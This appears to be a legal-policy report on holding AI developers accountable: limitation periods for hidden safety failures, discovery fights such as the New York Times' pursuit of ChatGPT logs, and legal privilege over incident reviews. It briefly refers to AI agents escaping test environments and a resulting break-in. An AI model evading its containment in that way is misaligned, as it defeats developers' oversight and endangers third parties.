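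The SEC's leaders estimated that the ruling cost the agency $1.1 billion in its first two years. Velikonja thinks that figure is almost certainly too high, because the SEC often waives payment for defendants who are bankrupt or who cooperate. From 8,197 enforcement cases filed between 2010 and 2018, she estimated that the ruling put between 20% and 80% of disgorgement at risk, depending on how broadly courts read it. She did not expect it to weaken deterrence much overall. It most clearly benefited individuals who had run long frauds against small investors. For insider trading, by contrast, an earlier study she cites found that only about 2% of disgorgement came from violations more than five years old.

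Congress responded on January 1, 2021, by giving the SEC ten years to seek disgorgement for violations that require proof of scienter, which means intent or, in most courts, recklessness. The limit for other violations is five years. The SEC also has ten years to seek injunctions and industry bans, whatever the defendant's state of mind. Time that a defendant spends outside the United States does not count toward these limits. Congress left the limit for civil penalties at five years, so the SEC can recover the profits of a seven-year-old fraud but cannot fine anyone for it.

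The Supreme Court made the longer period more useful in *Sripetch v. SEC*, decided on June 4, 2026. The SEC need not prove that investors lost money before a court orders disgorgement (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*). If an AI developer sold shares while hiding a dangerous test result, the SEC could seek the profits even if the share price rose for years afterwards.

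### Banks, sanctions and government contracts

In 1989, Congress set a ten-year limitation period for some bank frauds in the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act (FIRREA). Hundreds of savings institutions had failed, and investigators could not work through all the complicated frauds in five years. The Justice Department has ten years from the date a claim accrues to seek civil penalties under FIRREA for crimes such as lying to a federally insured bank, or mail or wire fraud that affects one.

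FIRREA defendants do not have to be banks. In February 2013 the Justice Department used the law to sue Standard & Poor's, the credit rating agency, alleging that between 2004 and 2007 it had falsely claimed its ratings of mortgage investments were independent. Under the five-year default, a suit for penalties would have been too late. Standard & Poor's settled with the department and a group of states for $1.375 billion in 2015. A developer that gave banks false assurances about a model's safety could face a similar claim, though the government would have to show fraud that affected an insured bank.

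The limitation period for sanctions violations became ten years on April 24, 2024. *Guidance on Extension of Statute of Limitations* (2024), from OFAC, the Treasury office that enforces sanctions, applies the longer period to every violation for which time had not already run out by that date. The usual justification is that evaders work through foreign intermediaries, whose dealings take years to trace. Faegre Drinker's *New and Extended Statute of Limitations for Many Sanctions Violations* predicts that companies will challenge applying the longer period to violations before the change, because Congress did not clearly make it retroactive. OFAC also announced that it would extend its record-keeping rule to ten years to match.

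The False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the federal government, requires a case to begin within six years of the violation or within three years of the date when the responsible federal official knew or should have known the key facts, whichever is later. No case may begin more than ten years after the violation. Congress added the three-year rule in 1986, as SCOTUSblog's *Expanding the time for private suits under the False Claims Act* (2019) notes. The Senate committee behind the change reasoned that fraud is deceptive by nature and that the government should not lose its rights because a deception worked.

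In *Cochise Consultancy, Inc. v. United States* (2019), as summarised by Justia, the rule helped a whistleblower, Billy Joe Hunt. In November 2013, he sued two defence contractors, accusing them of a fraud in Iraq that ended in early 2007. The six-year limit had passed, but he had told federal agents about the fraud less than three years before suing. The Supreme Court held that he could use the later deadline even though the government had not joined his case.

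### The FTC's limits, tolling agreements and late subpoenas

The FTC normally has only three years from an unfair or deceptive act to begin a case that could lead to refunds for consumers. The five-year default applies to its civil penalties, which it can seek mainly when a company has broken a rule or an earlier order. The FTC once avoided the three-year limit by asking courts for refunds under a different section of its statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). The agency has no fixed deadline for seeking an order to stop a practice, though a court will want evidence that the conduct is continuing or likely to recur.

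If OpenAI misled consumers about its safeguards in July 2026, the FTC would have until July 2029 to begin a case for refunds. The FTC's October document demands do not pause that period. A court fight as long as the accreditation council's would use up more than half of the three years.

Agencies often deal with delay through a tolling agreement, in which the company agrees not to count a set period towards the limitation period. According to the law firm Miller Canfield, the parties can use that time to discuss a settlement. A company might sign because the agency could otherwise sue at once on the evidence it has, which may look worse than the full record. But by signing, the company gives up a defence that might have ended the case. The law firm Akin Gump expected the ruling in *Kokesh v. SEC* to make the SEC speed up its investigations and seek these agreements more aggressively.

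An agency can usually still demand records after the limitation period has expired. Courts generally treat lateness as a defence to a lawsuit rather than a reason to block the investigation. In *Powell*, for example, the ordinary three-year limit had already passed. Old records can also bear on a recent violation. A 2026 test report might show that a developer knew a statement it made in 2031 was false. A developer would have the strongest grounds to resist if every possible remedy were plainly out of time, but that is rare while an agency can still seek an order about future conduct.

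### European fines

In Europe, a request for documents can restart the limitation period. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the Commission five years to fine a provider of general-purpose AI models, counted from the conduct or, if it was continuing or repeated, from the day it stops. A request for information, a request for access to a model, or the opening of proceedings starts a new five-year period. The Commission must impose the fine within ten years in all, although time does not run while its decision is before the Court of Justice. It then has five years to collect the fine once it is final. The regulation entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

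Limitation periods for competition fines follow much the same pattern. They are five years for cartels and abuses of market power, and three years for breaches of the rules on information requests and inspections. Under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, the period is five years for both kinds of breach. Under each law, investigative steps can restart the period, but the total cannot exceed twice the original length.

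A company therefore gains less by delaying its answers to the Commission than it would in the United States. But all of these European periods run even if the Commission has not discovered the violation. If a developer completes a violation and hides it for more than five years, a later request for information cannot revive the case.

### Penalties under the California and New York laws

California's SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek up to $1 million per violation but sets no limitation period. The state generally allows one year to sue for a penalty owed to the people of California, so that period probably applies. A court might start the period when the violation is discovered, or pause it if the developer fraudulently concealed the violation, but no court appears to have ruled on this for SB 53. The Attorney General might also treat a breach of SB 53 as an unlawful business practice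 under the state's unfair competition law, which allows four years but carries much smaller penalties per violation.

One year is short for a law about tests that developers run in private. Anthropic took about seven months to notice its model's January intrusion. California's lawmakers have given officials more time under the state's hazardous waste laws, which let the agency seek penalties for five years from the day it discovers the facts.

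New York's amended RAISE Act also sets no limitation period, so the state's general three-year limit for penalties created by statute would probably apply once the Act is in force. The attorney general has six years to sue over repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business, and a developer that kept breaking the RAISE Act might face that claim as well.

### Limits on private claims

An American investor must sue for securities fraud within two years of discovering the violation and within five years of its occurrence. In 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress lengthened these periods from one and three years. The two years begin when a reasonably diligent investor would have discovered the facts, including facts suggesting intent or recklessness. The five-year limit is a statute of repose, which late discovery does not extend. Investors who sue over a false statement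 in a prospectus generally have one year from discovery and no more than three from the offering, which will matter if OpenAI and Anthropic complete their share sales.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is more generous to people injured by a product. A claimant has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. She must also sue within ten years of the product reaching the market, or 25 if her injury was slow to appear. The directive expressly covers software, including AI, but applies only to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which has the same three-year and ten-year limits but no 25-year extension. Lawyers dispute whether the 1985 directive covers software.

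### A safety failure hidden from 2026 to 2032

Suppose a developer learns on April 1, 2026, that its new model has failed an important safety test. It hides the result, releases the model that day and tells customers, investors and a federal agency buying the model that the test went well. Nobody outside the company learns the truth until June 1, 2032, six years and two months later. The table assumes that the developer signed no tolling agreement and made no new false statement after April 1, 2026, and that no court would pause a limitation period for fraudulent concealment.

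| Claim | Further assumption | Last date to begin | Open on June 1, 2032? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC civil penalty | The developer misled investors when it sold them shares | April 1, 2031 | No |
| SEC disgorgement | It did so knowingly or recklessly, and profited | April 1, 2036 | Yes |
| FTC case for refunds | It deceived consumers | April 1, 2029 | No |
| FTC order to stop | The deception is continuing or likely to recur | None fixed | Yes |
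| FIRREA penalty | It used the false result to get a loan from an insured bank | April 1, 2036 | Yes |
| Sanctions penalty | The failure let a sanctioned company use the model that day | April 1, 2036 | Yes |
| False Claims Act suit | It billed the federal agency that day, and the responsible official could not have known before June 1, 2032 | June 1, 2035 | Yes |
| California SB 53 penalty | It made a false statement about catastrophic risk, and the one-year rule applies | April 1, 2027 | No |
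| New York RAISE Act penalty | None would help, as the Act was not yet in force | Not applicable | No |
| New York suit over persistent fraud | The last fraudulent act was on April 1, 2026 | April 1, 2032 | No |
| EU AI Act fine | The failure caused a serious incident, and the developer's duty to report it continued until June 1, 2032 | June 1, 2037 | Probably |
| US investors' fraud suit | Investors bought shares because of the false result | April 1, 2031 | No |
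| EU product liability claim | The model injured a user who could not have known the cause before June 1, 2032, and the court treats software as a product | June 1, 2035 | Probably |

Most of the American claims that have not expired require a link to investors, a bank, a sanctioned customer or a government contract. The SB 53 penalty, which most directly targets the developer's conduct, expires first. If the developer had deceived only the general public, the FTC might still order it to stop, but could no longer seek refunds.

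The European fine depends on whether a failure to report counts as continuing conduct. The developer would argue that it broke the duty once, when the report was due, and that the five-year limitation period began then. That argument could also defeat the fine because a breach completed in April 2026 would predate the Commission's power to fine. That power was due to begin in August 2026, or in August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

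New false statements would change several answers. If the developer repeated the false result in a 2030 prospectus, the SEC could seek a penalty for that statement until 2035. A false answer to a Commission information request in 2030 would be a separate violation with its own five-year limitation period. Long concealment usually requires new statements, so regulators may have more recent violations to pursue than the table shows, though they would have to find and prove them.

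### The case for and against longer periods

Longer periods are easiest to justify when a company controls nearly all the evidence. If the deadline can pass while only the company knows about a violation, the company does better by hiding it than by reporting it. Concealing an AI test failure may only require a few employees to stay silent, and the people at risk may never learn that a test took place. In *Gabelli*, the Court answered this concern by pointing to the SEC's tools for finding fraud, but that answer is much weaker for AI regulators that lack such tools.

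Companies object that they would have to defend themselves with stale evidence, as Troutman's *Supreme Court Recognizes Extended False Claims Act Statute of Limitations For Relators* puts it. After ten years, the engineer who approved a release may have changed employers several times, and her reasons may survive only in a short note. Missing evidence also hurts the regulator, which normally has to prove its case. But the company can be hurt more if an alarming test result survives and the message explaining it does not. A legislature that extends the time to sue should therefore also extend record-keeping duties, as OFAC set out to do.

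Safety standards also change. A method of isolating AI agents that seemed careful in 2026 may look reckless in 2036, and a judge may find it hard to ignore that harm followed. A statute can require courts to apply the standards of the time, but in a field this young there may be little agreement on what those standards were. The problem is much smaller when the accusation is deception, because lying about a test result was wrong in 2026 regardless of what engineers later learned about testing.

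Longer limitation periods may also lead regulators to work more slowly. Haynes Boone's *Congress Extends Statute of Limitations for SEC Disgorgement* predicted that the 2021 change would let SEC staff prolong investigations that were often already lengthy, and might encourage them to add fraud charges to qualify for the ten-year period. Delay does more damage in AI safety than in a case about past profits, because the developer may keep using the same flawed test on new models while officials investigate.

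The three-year rule in the False Claims Act limits that delay. A similar rule would suit concealed AI failures better than a flat ten-year period. It would set ten years as the outer limit and keep an ordinary five-year period for violations that nobody hid. Courts would still have to decide what an agency knew and when, the difficulty Chief Justice Roberts identified. A statute could reduce that difficulty by naming the official whose knowledge counts and starting the three years when that official receives a written report of the incident.

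## What private litigants can obtain

People harmed by an AI model can sue the developer without waiting for an agency to act. In the United States, though, they usually have to describe the wrongdoing convincingly before they can see the developer's records.

### From complaint to documents

In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers accused regional phone companies of secretly agreeing not to compete. They could show that the companies had stayed out of one another's territories, but had no facts that pointed to an agreement. The Supreme Court threw the case out, partly because discovery costs so much that companies may settle weak claims to avoid it. A complaint must now contain enough facts to make the claim "plausible on its face". In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the Court applied this test to all federal civil suits and told judges to disregard bare conclusions.

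This test is hard to pass when the defendant holds the evidence. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had rewritten its complaint once but still had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees. OpenAI's internal messages might have proved or disproved the accusation, but xAI can no longer ask for them unless it revives the case on appeal.

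xAI lost its suit against OpenAI but did not have to pay OpenAI's legal fees. The judge refused OpenAI's request for $1 million because xAI's allegations, though inadequate, were not "objectively specious", as Konnath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*.

A plaintiff generally can't use discovery to find out whether she has a claim. Federal Rule 27 allows testimony before a suit only to preserve evidence that might be lost. Some states allow more. A Texas judge can allow a deposition, in which a witness answers lawyers' questions under oath, to investigate a potential claim. After a plaintiff sues in federal court, she normally can't begin discovery until the two sides' lawyers have met to plan it, and many judges then postpone it until they have ruled on a motion to dismiss.

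A judge can order early disclosure for good cause. Apple obtained such an order after suing OpenAI on July 10, 2026, over the alleged theft of hardware secrets by former Apple employees. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) describes the order, which Judge Edward Davila issued on October 13. He gave the defendants 14 days to produce guides for interviewing Apple employees, some chat messages, and copies of devices, but five days for material they had already collected. He refused to order early production of all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries for consumer devices.

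The judge called Apple's concerns about preserving some of the evidence "well-taken", according to *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* (Schliep, 2026). Even so, Apple needed three months to get an order for a fairly narrow set of records.

In ordinary federal discovery, a plaintiff can request documents and data, and the defendant has 30 days to answer or object. The plaintiff can also ask up to 25 written questions and take up to ten depositions without special permission. Under Rule 30(b)(6), the plaintiff can list subjects and require the company to prepare someone to testify about them on its behalf, which prevents employees from each answering that a colleague would know.

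Rule 26 limits these requests to unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. Judges assess proportionality by weighing the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's access to the information, the parties' resources, the value of the evidence in resolving the dispute, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. A rich developer that holds nearly all the evidence will struggle to show that a request is disproportionate.

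Developers have a better defence when they can argue that the records are irrelevant to the claim. A mother who sues over ChatGPT's advice to her son could probably get OpenAI's tests of how the model responds to suicidal users, but she would have little claim to tests of whether the model can break into computers. An examiner with a general right of access could read both sets of tests on the same visit.

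The plaintiff can also subpoena third parties under Rule 45, including cloud companies and evaluators such as METR, though the judge must protect them from significant expense. If a party disobeys a discovery order, Rule 37 lets the judge treat disputed facts as proved, exclude evidence, or decide the case against that party.

### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, accusing them of copying its articles to build their AI products. The suit is now one of 16 consolidated copyright cases, according to the National Law Review (2026). The plaintiffs want to know what OpenAI copied and how often ChatGPT repeats it, and OpenAI alone holds most of that evidence.

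In a motion for sanctions, the *Times* and the other publishers write that they first requested training records in February 2024 (News Plaintiffs, 2026). That September, OpenAI told the court it had no tools to search its training data efficiently. The judge had OpenAI set up a tightly controlled system in a single room in San Francisco, where the plaintiffs could run their own searches.

OpenAI was deleting chats when users requested it or its privacy policies required it. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to preserve and set apart all output logs it would otherwise delete, including those users had asked it to erase. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to people who had nothing to do with the case. Its duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended that September, but it had to keep those it had already saved.

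The plaintiffs then sought 20 million conversations from which OpenAI had removed identifying details. OpenAI proposed to search this sample and hand over only the conversations involving the plaintiffs' works. Magistrate Judge Wang, in her *Order* of November 7, 2025, required OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why removing identifying details and the court's existing confidentiality order failed to protect its users. She also cited a case in which another judge had ordered Anthropic to give music publishers a complete sample of 5 million records. District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed her ruling in January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

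OpenAI had earlier defended its approach to sampling with Cochran's formula, a standard way to work out how many items to draw at random in order to estimate a proportion:

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

Here *n* is the sample size, *p* the expected proportion, *e* the margin of error and *z* a number set by the desired level of confidence (1.96 for 95%). If *p* is one half and the margin of error is one percentage point, a sample of 9,604 conversations is enough for 95% confidence.

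Such a sample is of little use for finding rare events. Suppose ChatGPT reproduced an article in one conversation out of every 100,000. A sample of 9,604 would probably contain no examples, whereas 20 million conversations would contain about 200. A regulator looking for rare misbehaviour in agent transcripts would have the same problem.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the logs predate a filter OpenAI added to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. Wang also found that OpenAI had not properly prepared Vinnie Monaco, the employee it chose to testify on its behalf, according to extracts from her ruling published by the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026).

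Monaco testified again on April 8. The News Plaintiffs claim that his answers showed OpenAI could search its data all along, and they accuse it of deleting or compressing billions of conversations. In July they asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20-million sample and to find that the logs show, or would have shown, systematic copying. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). Moreno (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* that OpenAI told the court in August it had neither violated the preservation order nor misrepresented its ability to search. No ruling on the motion has been found.

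The News Plaintiffs count at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six settlement conferences. By July 2026 the *Times* had spent more than $28 million on its court cases against AI companies, the Los Angeles Times reports. An injured person usually depends on lawyers who work for a share of any award, and few such lawyers could finance litigation on that scale.

### Internal papers from other suits

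Elon Musk's suit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission made more of the company's internal history public. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist, testified in October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors before they removed Sam Altman in 2023. The memo accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. In January 2026 the court unsealed more evidence, including journal entries from 2017 in which Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, weighed turning the non-profit into a company without Musk. OpenAI replied that Musk had quoted the entries selectively.

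These papers mostly concern money, control and trust, because those were the issues in the case. They contain much less about how OpenAI tested its models. Musk also had the money to continue the lawsuit and, as the owner of a competing AI company, a commercial reason to sue.

Private litigants who want executives' own messages often have to argue further over who searches the executives' phones. In *Opinion & Order re: Production of Text and Social Media Messages*, Magistrate Judge Wang (2025) recounts the copyright plaintiffs' complaint that personal lawyers for Altman and Brockman did the first privacy review of the two executives' messages. A developer could use the same arrangement when answering an agency's demand.

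Families who sue over chatbots often start with good evidence, because the conversations are on the user's phone. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 with extensive records of his exchanges with ChatGPT. They needed discovery mainly to learn what OpenAI knew about the danger and why it released the model when it did. Unlike an agency's demand, discovery also lets the defendant request information from the family. OpenAI requested a list of the people who had attended Adam's memorial, which the family's lawyers called harassment.

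Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies, whose chatbot her son had used before his suicide, survived most of a motion to dismiss in May 2025. But the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury saw the company's records. The same month, New Mexico's attorney general, who was suing Meta over child safety, filed some of Meta's internal messages. According to the state, they showed that Mark Zuckerberg had resisted stricter limits on minors' use of Meta's AI companions. Meta said the state had chosen misleading extracts.

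### The San Francisco suit against five developers

On November 12, 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in state court in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies cannot control their models and asks the court to bar further development of the most advanced ones. In September, Florida filed a narrower motion to ban new OpenAI models without outside oversight, which was still pending in November, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

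The complaint cites news reports of rogue agents, executives' warnings and a risk disclosure from Anthropic's planned share offering, all of which are public. Discovery could reach the companies' incident lists and safety tests. The suit also attacks the companies' growing reliance on AI to develop AI, as CBS News explains in *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, so discovery could perhaps reach records of how they use their models internally.

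California's rules help the non-profits because a plaintiff can request documents ten days after serving the complaint, and a motion to dismiss does not automatically stop discovery, though a judge can pause it. The companies will probably first challenge the non-profits' right to sue. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under California's unfair competition law has had to show that the practice cost it money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, but not by spending that time only on preparing to sue. As of early December, no ruling in the San Francisco case was public.

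### Investors and shareholders

Congress made discovery harder for investors in 1995 because it believed companies were paying to settle weak fraud suits. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, discovery stops automatically while a motion to dismiss is pending. During that time, a judge can allow only specific requests that are necessary to preserve evidence or prevent undue prejudice, and the company must preserve all relevant records.

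The complaint must contain facts that strongly suggest intent or recklessness. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the inference of intent or recklessness must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. If a developer's prospectus says its safeguards work, an investor who suspects that executives had read reports of repeated failures would need details of those reports before she could request them. Investors' lawyers therefore rely heavily on former employees and leaks.

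Under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, shareholders with a proper purpose, such as investigating mismanagement, can also ask to inspect a Delaware corporation's records before suing. They need only a credible basis for suspecting mismanagement. Anthropic PBC and OpenAI Group PBC are both Delaware corporations.

A shareholder of Blue Bell Creameries used his right to inspect company records after contaminated ice cream killed three people in 2015. The board's minutes contained no regular discussion of food safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed him to sue the directors for failing to oversee the company's most important risk. An AI developer's shareholder could make a similar argument if the board's minutes barely mentioned AI agents escaping from test environments.

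Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. The law now lists the records that a shareholder can normally inspect, including board minutes, materials given to directors for their decisions, annual financial statements for the past three years, and questionnaires on directors' independence. Emails are not on the list, although the Delaware Supreme Court had ordered access to them in *KT4 Partners v. Palantir* (2019) because the company did business informally. If a company has no minutes, a judge can order the nearest equivalent. For anything else, the shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the record is essential to her purpose.

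The change matters a good deal for AI safety because many important decisions happen below board level. Board minutes would show whether OpenAI's directors discussed the June 27 alert, but would not include the on-call staff's messages about it.

### Disclosure in European product cases

Most European courts offer nothing like American discovery. The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives a limited form of discovery to people injured by products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

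The claimant must first present facts and evidence that make her claim for compensation plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, to the extent necessary and proportionate. The court must protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who may read a document. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, which could spare a claimant from decoding millions of log entries.

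If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can rebut the presumption. The claimant still has to prove her injury, and normally also that the defect caused it, but the court presumes causation if the injury is of a kind that the defect typically causes. If a defect or its causal link to the injury is excessively difficult to prove despite disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, the court presumes it once the claimant shows that it is likely.

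The directive is harsher on a company that withholds records than the American rule on lost data, which requires proof of intent for the most severe sanctions. But a company must disclose only evidence "at its disposal", so a developer that had lawfully deleted its test results could argue that it has withheld nothing.

The directive protects only individuals who suffer death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to certain property or data. Hugging Face could not have used it after the July break-in, and nobody can use it to examine a model that never reached the market. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability directive, which would have let people seek disclosure about high-risk AI systems before suing.

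### Regulators and litigants compared

| | American regulator | Private litigant in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A possible violation for an FTC civil investigative demand; none for a 6(b) order or bank examination | A plausible claim of injury; for Delaware inspections, a credible basis to suspect mismanagement |
| Timing | Before any lawsuit | Usually after suing, and often only after defeating a motion to dismiss; Delaware inspections can come first |
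| Reach | Subjects within the agency's authority, across several companies at once | Unprivileged material that is relevant to the case and proportionate |
| Cost | The public or the industry pays the agency; the company pays to comply | Each side normally pays its own costs; the *New York Times* has spent over $28 million on its AI cases |
| Confidentiality | Secret by default, though some material may emerge in a lawsuit | Confidentiality orders cover most documents until a party files them or uses them at trial |
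| Remedy | Penalties, refunds or orders to change conduct, as the statute allows | Damages, a court order or a settlement |

Private plaintiffs have one clear advantage over regulators because they do not need an official to take an interest. In the copyright litigation, OpenAI quotes 20 briefs in support of its fair use defence, including one from the US government (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Democratic lawmakers have complained that the Justice Department ignored proper procedure when it made a statement in the case (Weld, 2026, *Dems Say DOJ Flouted Procedure With OpenAI MDL Letter*). The newspapers can continue their suit whatever position the government takes.

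Court cases also put documents on the public record. Litigants cannot freely publish what they receive in discovery, but the public can usually read what they file with a motion or show to a jury. Under *Kamakana v. Honolulu* (2006), federal courts in California require "compelling reasons" to seal papers filed with a motion that could decide a case. The FTC can close an investigation without publishing the records it read.

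Most suits settle, and a developer can pay to avoid a trial. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a suit over pirated books. Private plaintiffs also generally must have already suffered harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists. The Supreme Court held that those whose reports had never gone to a lender or other business could not recover damages in federal court. If engineers catch an escaped AI agent before it does any damage, perhaps nobody could sue.

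### How private suits and official investigations help each other

OpenAI president Greg Brockman's journal became public through Musk's suit against the company, and in March 2026 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give portions of it to the newspapers and authors suing it for copyright infringement. Regulators can read unsealed filings and ask for the documents behind them. A confidentiality order may stop a plaintiff from sharing sealed documents, but an agency can demand them from the developer, which has already found and sorted them for the lawsuit.

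Plaintiffs routinely request whatever a company has given to the government. The FTC's statute exempts material obtained through its demands from public records requests, so plaintiffs have to ask the company for it. In the Enron and WorldCom cases in 2002, federal judges lifted the automatic stay on discovery so that investors could get documents the companies had already produced to investigators. Other judges have refused such requests. A company that shares privileged papers with an agency may lose the right to withhold them from later plaintiffs.

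An agency's victory can save private plaintiffs even more work. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the SEC had proved in court that a company misled its shareholders. The Supreme Court held that the company could not dispute that point again when a shareholder sued for damages. Companies often avoid this by settling with the agency without admitting anything.

Officials who sue also have to use discovery. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's lack of transparency has left the full extent of its violations unknown, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says its response to the hack has been extensive and transparent. If the case survives a motion to dismiss, the state can request an incident list that would help resolve this disagreement, and private plaintiffs can read whatever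 the state files publicly.

This exchange can also cross borders. In *Intel v. Advanced Micro Devices* (2004), AMD had complained to the European Commission about Intel's conduct, then asked a Californian court for documents Intel had produced in a private suit in Alabama so it could pass them to the Commission. The Supreme Court held that American law allowed the court to order Intel to hand them over but did not require it to. The Commission said it did not want the documents, and the Californian court denied AMD's request.

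## Legal limits on access and the protection of what is handed over

A developer with no good objection to a demand as a whole may still be able to withhold particular documents. It will most often rely on legal privilege, which can be asserted against both agencies and private plaintiffs, however relevant the document is.

### Privilege and incident reviews

In the 1970s, auditors found that a foreign subsidiary of the drug company Upjohn had paid foreign officials to win business. Upjohn's lawyers sent questionnaires to its managers abroad, and the tax authorities later demanded the answers. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege protected the answers because the managers had given them so that Upjohn could get legal advice, even though many of the managers had no power to act on that advice. OpenAI could likewise withhold what its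 engineers told company lawyers about the July break-in.

Privilege covers what people tell lawyers, not the facts they describe. An investigator can ask an engineer what she saw on June 27 even if she has already told a lawyer. An alert ticket also does not become privileged when someone forwards it to the legal department.

A separate rule protects work product, meaning documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. An opponent can get the factual parts by showing that it has a substantial need for the information and no other reasonable way to obtain it. Judges almost never order disclosure of the lawyers' own analysis.

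Capital One, an American bank, tested that rule after a hacker took data on about 100 million people in the United States in 2019. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a security firm, to help with such incidents. After the breach, its outside lawyers signed a new agreement with Mandiant for much the same work, and Mandiant sent its report to the lawyers. Customers suing the bank asked for the report, and in May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to produce it. A district judge upheld the order the next month. The bank would have needed a similar report even if nobody had sued. It had also classed Mandiant's retainer as a business expense and shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants.

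After a data breach, the retailer Target ran one investigation for the business and a separate one to inform its lawyers. In 2015, a judge let it withhold most of the records from the second.

OpenAI describes CrowdStrike as an expert retained to assist its lawyers. But OpenAI also had to learn how its agents had escaped before it could safely run more tests, so it would have needed that analysis even without the threat of a lawsuit. Under the reasoning in the Capital One case, a judge could well order OpenAI to produce CrowdStrike's findings on causes and repairs. OpenAI would have a stronger claim to withhold memos in which lawyers assess its liability.

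Whether attorney-client privilege protects a company's internal review may depend on the court. In *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014), the D.C. Circuit let a defence contractor withhold records of an internal fraud inquiry that federal rules required, because getting legal advice was one of the inquiry's significant purposes. The federal appeals court for California requires legal advice to be the primary purpose, which is harder to prove when a review is also meant to guide fixes.

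European law protects fewer legal communications than American law does. In competition investigations, the Commission can read a company's correspondence with its in-house lawyers, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010). The protection covers only communications with independent lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area, so advice from an American law firm is not formally protected. If courts apply the same rule to the AI Act, the Commission could read incident memos that an American court would let the developer withhold.

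### Why sharing with an agency waives privilege

A company under investigation may want to hand over privileged documents to earn lenient treatment. Privilege exists so that clients can speak freely to their lawyers, and most courts won't let a company waive it for one opponent while keeping it against another. Qwest, a telephone company, gave the SEC and the Justice Department more than 220,000 pages of privileged documents under confidentiality agreements. Investors suing Qwest then asked for the same pages, and in 2006 a federal appeals court held that Qwest had to produce them. Another appeals court had accepted such selective waiver in 1978, but few courts have followed it.

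Congress made an exception for banks in 2006. Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), anyone who gives information to a banking agency in the course of supervision keeps any privilege against everyone else. A bank can therefore show examiners a lawyer's memo without losing the right to withhold it from customers. The exception would not have protected Mandiant's report, because the judges decided that it was not work product.

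The words "any person" in section 1828(x) could also cover an AI developer that gives banking examiners documents about a service it provides to a bank. The section would not protect the same documents if the developer gave them to the FTC. An AI statute without a similar exception would give developers a good reason to withhold their lawyers' incident reviews from inspectors. But a generous exception might encourage developers to send every safety review through lawyers, so a legislature should also specify that test results and incident timelines are not privileged.

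### Self-incrimination

An American company cannot refuse to produce records on the ground that they would incriminate it. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves, and since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) the Supreme Court has refused to extend that right to corporations. Employees who hold company records cannot use their own Fifth Amendment right to withhold them either. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the president and sole shareholder of two companies had to produce their records even though doing so might incriminate him, but prosecutors could not tell a jury that he had personally produced them.

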